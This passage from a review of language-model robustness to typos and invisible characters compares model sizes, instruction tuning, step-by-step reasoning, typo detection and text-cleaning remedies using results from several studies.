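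Better evidence comes from Otmakhova and colleagues, who made one small change to each of about 100 mathematics problems and compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. These are the instability scores:

| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misspelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capitals | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The two larger models were steadier than the smallest in all but one case. The results show no further benefit beyond 70 billion parameters, but differences of 3 or 4 problems could be due to chance. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored between 0 and 3 on all three changes.

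Changing capitals affects large models more in tasks that depend on capitals. When the task was to find names, it gave the large models instability scores of 9 to 15, because a capital letter is one of the main signs of a name in English. On a test of following precise instructions, the scores were 5 to 13. Models sometimes treated capitals in the request as a cue to write in capitals. Some of this instability may be ordinary variation between runs, which the score also counts. Extra spaces are another exception, because in *Brittlebench* they hurt Claude Opus 4.5 more than typos did.

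### Why mathematics often suffers more than reading

A passage usually contains several clues to the answer, so a model can miss a word and still get the question right. But a mathematics problem usually gives each quantity only once, and the answer depends on all of them.

Noise can cause more errors when a task requires every fact than when the text repeats the answer. Suppose a model reads each damaged fact correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If a mathematics problem requires five facts, the model reads them all correctly in 77% of cases (0.95⁵). If a passage states the answer twice, the model misreads both statements only 0.25% of the time. A larger model that reads 99% of facts correctly would get all five facts in 95% of the mathematics problems, but it could hardly improve on the passages, where the smaller model already finds the answer 99.75% of the time.

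The results from Zhu and colleagues support this only in part. These are the averages for their four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with typos in 10% of words. The last two columns correct for guessing by dividing the points lost by the clean score above chance:

| Task | Points lost, neighbouring key | Points lost, transposed | Share lost, neighbouring key | Share lost, transposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
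| Yes-or-no questions on passages | 9.2 | 7.2 | 26% | 20% |
| Physical tasks, two options | 16.3 | 16.2 | 55% | 55% |
| Continuing a text, four options | 13.6 | 14.9 | 37% | 41% |
| School mathematics | 12.9 | 24.2 | 19% | 35% |

Transpositions hurt mathematics more than the passages, both in points lost and in the share of the above-chance score lost. Under neighbouring-key errors, mathematics lost more points than the passages but a smaller share. The physical tasks lost the largest share under both kinds of error. They need little calculation, but they are short, and their two options may differ by only a word or two. A lack of spare clues therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps a task requires.

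Other studies also found arithmetic fragile, even with the numbers intact. When Cao and colleagues asked several kinds of question about scrambled dialogues, performance tended to drop most on the arithmetic ones, even with GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues found that typos in 10% of words barely changed the Qwen3 family's score on judging whether one sentence follows from another, although that task has three options, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Even when the numbers are protected, typos can affect words such as "each", "twice" and "fewer", and misreading one of them can make every later step wrong.

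Larger models do better on both passages and mathematics, but they can eliminate the recoverable errors sooner on passages. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, lost almost no accuracy to transpositions on passages but still lost some in mathematics, where some of the remaining errors probably come from changed numbers.

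## Whether instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning change the trend

Developers instruction-tune chatbots and train many of them to reason step by step before answering. Both kinds of training usually raise scores on clean text, but their effect on typo tolerance is less clear. Few researchers have checked whether that effect differs between small and large models.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

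Zhao and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models, with typos in 0%, 10%, 40% and 70% of words. The tuned models generally scored higher, but with typos in 10% or 40% of words, they often lost at least as many points as the base models. In school mathematics, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% on clean text to about 33% with typos in 40% of words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning does not improve robustness and may make models more brittle.

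Points lost are weak evidence that the tuned models are more brittle, because they had more points to lose. Zhao and colleagues show the base models' scores only in a chart and don't report their relative drops. The results show that tuned models are still vulnerable to typos, but not that tuning made them more vulnerable.

The mathematics test may also have put the tuned models at a disadvantage. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, but the researchers cut off every answer after 200 tokens. Such models tend to write long solutions, and typos could make these longer if the model restates the problem first. A model that understood every word could reach the limit before giving its answer.

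Zhao and colleagues averaged the three sizes in each family before comparing tuned and untuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning changes the benefit of size. The averages could hide opposite effects, such as tuning making a small model more fragile and a large one less so. They broke down results by size only for the tuned models, where the larger Gemma and OLMo models had smaller relative drops. Size also helped with typos in the controlled experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch to predict text, without instruction tuning. So size seems to help with or without tuning, but the two experiments differ too much to show whether tuning makes it help more or less.

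Kodavali and Singh tested four models in both forms. This is how they did on MMLU with typos in half of the words:

| Model | Clean accuracy, base | Clean accuracy, tuned | Points lost, base | Points lost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.6% | 56.9% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.8% | 50.2% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 68.0% | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 59.6% | 6.4 | 5.7 |

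The tuned version lost less in two pairs and more in the other two. Most of these differences are too small to mean much, since regenerating the typos with different random choices typically changed MMLU scores by 0.5 to 1 point. The exception is Gemma 7B, whose tuned version lost almost twice as many points as the base version. A higher starting score can't explain this, because the tuned version started 11.5 points lower.

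However, this difference disappeared on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the test with ten answer options. With typos in half of the words, Gemma 7B had a relative drop of 9.5% in its base form and 9.2% in its tuned form. The figures were 10.8% and 10.1% for Llama, and 9.4% and 10.7% for Mistral. (Gemma 2 2B is hard to judge on this test, because both versions scored below 10% on clean text and above 20% with typos.)

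Kodavali and Singh describe tuned models as more resilient, but they base this on a different experiment. They changed the request, for example by asking for four answers instead of two, and checked whether the model complied. This has little to do with reading misspelt words.

### Tuning on damaged questions

Ordinary tuning may do little for typo tolerance because most of the example requests contain few typos, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. Tuning also uses far less text than pretraining. The models in *Jais 3* (2026), for instance, were tuned on about 41 billion tokens, while most of the models they were built from had been pretrained on about 22 trillion. A model probably learns most of what it knows about misspellings before tuning begins.

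Developers can also deliberately include damaged questions in the tuning. The Jais 3 family has six models for Arabic speakers, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. When native speakers tried damaged questions on an earlier Jais model, it almost always interpreted them correctly, but it failed when a typo produced another real word. One changed letter turned a question about the physical benefits of fasting (*al-siyām*) into one about the hunter (*al-sayyād*), and the model wrote about the benefits of hunting.

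To correct this, the Jais team prepared a set of examples in four steps:

1. Native speakers wrote 1,392 questions. Most contained misspellings, words run together, dialect mixed into standard Arabic or false premises, and the rest posed moral dilemmas.
2. Google's Gemma 4 wrote five variations of each question, and the team removed near-duplicates.
3. Gemma 4 answered the remaining questions, half of them with a written chain of reasoning.
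4. Three other models checked whether each answer dealt with the intended question, and the team discarded the answers that failed.

This left 5,131 examples, which made up 0.007% of the tokens used in tuning. The team's account of the data doesn't compare models tuned with and without these examples, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

The team also prepared 10,000 questions with misspellings that could be corrected in more than one way. In a request to compare start-ups in Riyadh and "Duba", for example, "Duba" could be a misspelling of Dubai or the correct name of a Saudi town. The example answers assumed the likelier meaning when that was safe and asked the user to clarify when a wrong guess could make the answer useless. The team left these examples out because the final model no longer had trouble with such questions. *Jais 3* does not explain what solved the problem.

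When a question is too garbled for anyone to recover, the best response is often to ask the user what they meant. Most tests would mark this wrong, because they accept only the answer to the original question. A model tuned to ask for clarification could therefore seem less tolerant of typos while being more helpful to users.

The Jais 3 models would be well suited to testing whether tuning changes the benefit of size. All six went through nearly the same tuning, and the team has published versions of each from before and after it. Other researchers could measure how much typos lower performance at both stages for every size.

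### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning could help a model work out what a misspelt word means by checking possible readings against the rest of the question. It could also hurt accuracy if the model misreads a word early on and bases every later step on the mistake. Experiments have found evidence of both effects.

Romanou and colleagues found a small benefit. They had Claude Opus 4.5 answer their six multiple-choice tests both directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning first. They then altered the questions with typos, missing common words or extra spaces, and pooled the results:

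| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered questions | Points lost | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 3.0% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning first | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 2.6% | 1.34 |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points. This is unlikely to be chance across tens of thousands of questions, but few users would notice it. The error ratio hardly changed, so the alterations increased the number of wrong answers by about a third with or without reasoning. Romanou and colleagues do not report accuracy for typos separately. They also left out questions for which their program could not find an answer in the model's output, which would hide any harm typos did to the answers' format.

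Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4, which has a setting for how much it reasons. They compared no reasoning with high reasoning on 100 questions per task, with typos in 10% of words:

| Task | Clean accuracy, off / on | Points lost, neighbouring key, off / on | Points lost, transposed letters, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on passages | 88% / 89% | 11 / 19 | 1 / 3 |
| Physical tasks | 95% / 91% | 16 / 8 | 7 / 1 |
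| Continuing a text | 83% / 86% | 6 / 23 | −3 / 8 |
| School mathematics | 97% / 96% | 4 / 9 | 15 / 23 |
| Average | 90.8% / 90.5% | 9.3 / 14.7 | 5.0 / 8.7 |

(A negative figure means that the score rose.)

On average, step-by-step reasoning increased the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors by more than 50%. Accuracy on clean text was almost the same with and without reasoning, so a higher starting score can't explain the larger losses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning carries early misreadings forward instead of correcting them.

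The evidence that reasoning increases the loss from typos is thin, because most of the difference comes from one task. With neighbouring-key errors, the model gave 37 fewer correct answers out of 400 without reasoning and 59 fewer with it. Of the 22 extra losses, 17 were on the task of choosing the best continuation of a text. Without that task, the average losses would be 10.3 points without reasoning and 12.0 with it. On the physical tasks, reasoning halved the loss. The overall difference of 5.5 points is only about twice its standard error, if the losses with and without reasoning vary independently.

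Zhu and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-4o, and it seemed to reduce the harm from typos outside mathematics. Averaged over the three non-mathematics tasks, the model lost 9.7 points to neighbouring-key errors when it answered directly and 5.7 when it reasoned first. With transposed letters, it lost 3.0 points when it answered directly and 0.3 when it reasoned first. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that reasoning makes the model more sensitive to typos.

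Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean math problems from 42% to 90%. On problems with transposed letters, it raised accuracy from 40% to 70%. The accuracy lost to transposed letters therefore grew from 2 points to 20, but a user who makes typos would still get more correct answers with reasoning.

Reasoning helped most under a very different kind of noise. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, an early version of their study, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every visible one in school mathematics problems. With reasoning off, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 43.4%, a relative drop of 54%. With reasoning on, it fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, a relative drop of 40%.

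The benefit persisted when Zhuo and colleagues made the problems longer by adding background text that was irrelevant to the solution. The model's accuracy with one invisible character after each visible one was:

| Background text added | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 57.5% |
| Short | 37.0% | 56.6% |
| Medium | 28.9% | 44.5% |
| Long | 5.2% | 22.3% |

Reasoning hardly helped with two or three invisible characters after each visible one, when the model scored 7% or less in either mode.

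### Why the results on reasoning disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of noise. Invisible characters leave the original text fully recoverable, but the typos used by Zhu and colleagues could change numbers. Reasoning cannot restore the original numbers, so even a model that reasons well will then solve the wrong problem.

A hypothetical example shows how reasoning can improve a model's reading and still increase the points it loses. Suppose that typos make 20% of problems impossible to recover, and that a model answering directly also misreads 10% of the rest. It keeps 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of its correct answers. Now suppose that reasoning removes every misreading, so that the model keeps 80%. With GPT-4o's clean scores in mathematics, the results would be:

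| | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 42% | 30% | 12 | 28% |
| Reasoning first | 90% | 72% | 18 | 20% |

The model that reasons loses more points even though it reads perfectly. In GPT-4o's actual results, the relative drop was also larger with reasoning, at 22% compared with 5% for direct answers. But the direct score is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, since neighbouring-key errors raised it from 42% to 50%. If errors changed a number in about a fifth of the problems, that alone might cause a drop close to the 22% seen with reasoning.

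This explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.4, whose clean accuracy was the same in both modes. Changed numbers also seem unlikely to matter much when the task is to choose the continuation of a text. Either the result on that task is partly chance, or long reasoning really does cause errors there, perhaps because the model treats a misspelt detail as meaningful. Repeating the test with 1,000 questions and fresh typos would help show which is right.

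Some evidence suggests that noise damages the reasoning itself. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of Claude's written reasoning from 0 to 100, and the alterations lowered the average by roughly 2 points. Better-rated reasoning also led to correct answers more often. They infer that reasoning protects a model only when noise has not spoiled the reasoning. However, their instructions to GPT-5 included the correct answer. Although they removed Claude's final answer and told GPT-5 to ignore whether it was right, GPT-5 may still have rated reasoning lower when it led toward a wrong option, which would account for part of the link between quality and accuracy.

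The experiments also used different forms of reasoning, so a result from one may not hold for the other. Chain-of-thought prompting usually produces a short explanation, while the built-in reasoning modes of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 can produce much longer reasoning.

None of these experiments compared several sizes of one model family with reasoning on and off, so they don't show whether reasoning changes the benefit of size. The closest evidence comes from the AIME problems used by Zhao and colleagues, which require long solutions, although there are no results for the same problems without reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model held up better on these problems than the two smaller ones, which suggests that size can still help when models reason at length.

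The main Korean results, by contrast, come from models that had no room to reason before answering, because Lee and Lee limited each exam answer to eight tokens. The larger EXAONE model's greater losses on these exams are therefore weak evidence of how the two sizes would compare if both reasoned first.

### Reasoning only when there is a typo

Reasoning costs time and money, so Lee and Lee looked for a way to use it only on questions with typos. They first recorded the numbers inside each model at the last token of clean and misspelt questions. For every layer, they calculated how well these numbers separated the two groups:

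separation = squared distance between the two groups' averages ÷ total spread within the groups

They chose the layer with the highest value and trained a simple classifier on it to recognise questions with typos. The model reasons step by step when the classifier detects a typo and answers directly otherwise.

Lee and Lee trained the classifier on three kinds of typo and tested it on a fourth, to check that it had not just memorised particular errors. The probability that it gave a misspelt question a higher typo score than a clean one averaged 92% for the smaller EXAONE model and 94% for the larger one, where chance would be 50%. Transposed letters were the easiest to detect and missing final consonants the hardest, because leaving out a final consonant always produces another valid syllable.

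The signal also appeared when the model answered a misspelt question correctly, so it was not only a sign of a coming wrong answer. Both model sizes therefore detect a problem with the text, even when they fail to use that information.

Lee and Lee report that their method keeps much of the accuracy gained from reasoning with a fraction of the compute. This makes it practical, but reasoning may raise accuracy on clean questions as much as on noisy ones.

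### Rewriting, spell-checking and warnings

Another approach is to have the model clean up the text before it answers. Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3 to remove the noisy characters from the mathematics problems. When the problems had one invisible character after each visible one, this instruction raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8% with reasoning on, and from 43.4% to 66.0% with reasoning off. Showing it one example of a cleaned-up problem raised its accuracy with reasoning off to 78.8%.

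The quality of the rewriting mattered a great deal. Without the instruction, and with reasoning off, the model solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with errors, and 33% of those it did not rewrite. Part of this difference must come from the problems themselves, since short and simple ones are easier both to rewrite and to solve. When the instruction led the model to rewrite almost every problem, it solved 76% of those it rewrote correctly.

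Rewriting seems to matter less for ordinary typos. In the later version of the study, forbidding the same model to rewrite problems with typos in 30% of words lowered its accuracy by less than a point. The instruction about invisible characters may have helped because it identified the kind of noise and gave a sufficient fix, which was to delete it. Typos have no such simple fix, because the model has to work out which letter is wrong and what should replace it.

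Zhu and colleagues tried three remedies for ordinary typos with Llama 3.1 8B: a spell-checker, a warning that the text might contain errors, and having the model correct the text before answering. They report how much of the lost accuracy each remedy recovered, which gives these scores on 100 questions per task:

| Remedy | Passages, neighbouring key | Passages, transposed letters | Mathematics, neighbouring key | Mathematics, transposed letters |
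|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Spell-checker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Warning | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Model corrects the text first | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |

(On clean text, the model scored 83% on the passages and 81% in mathematics.)

The spell-checker made little difference. The warning lowered the score in all four cases, perhaps because it led the model to doubt correct words. Having the model correct the text helped with one kind of typo in mathematics, but it cut the scores on the passages to 11% and 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the model rewriting details that the questions depended on. That can't be the whole explanation, because these were yes-or-no questions and guessing would have scored about 50%. The model must often have failed to answer yes or no at all.

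Solved examples don't seem to make up for typos either. Zhao and colleagues gave their tuned models zero, one, three or five examples before each question, and put typos in the examples too. Adding up to three examples raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen3 models, but the gap between clean and noisy text stayed almost the same. The example that helped Qwen3 with invisible characters showed it how to clean up the text, but these examples did not.

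A separate correction program can make a question worse. Lee and Lee ran a Korean grammar correction program on some of their misspelt exam questions. It fixed simple errors that left letters outside their syllables, but did not fix typos that formed valid syllables. In one badly damaged question about accounting information, it dropped the word "accounting" and produced a fluent question about information in general.

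Rewriting helped more in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments than in Zhu and colleagues', and one reason may be whether the answering model still had the original text. Qwen3 rewrote each problem as part of its own answer, so the original remained in its context. When Llama 3.3 70B corrected questions for a smaller model, the smaller model received only the corrected version and could not recover anything the correction had removed.
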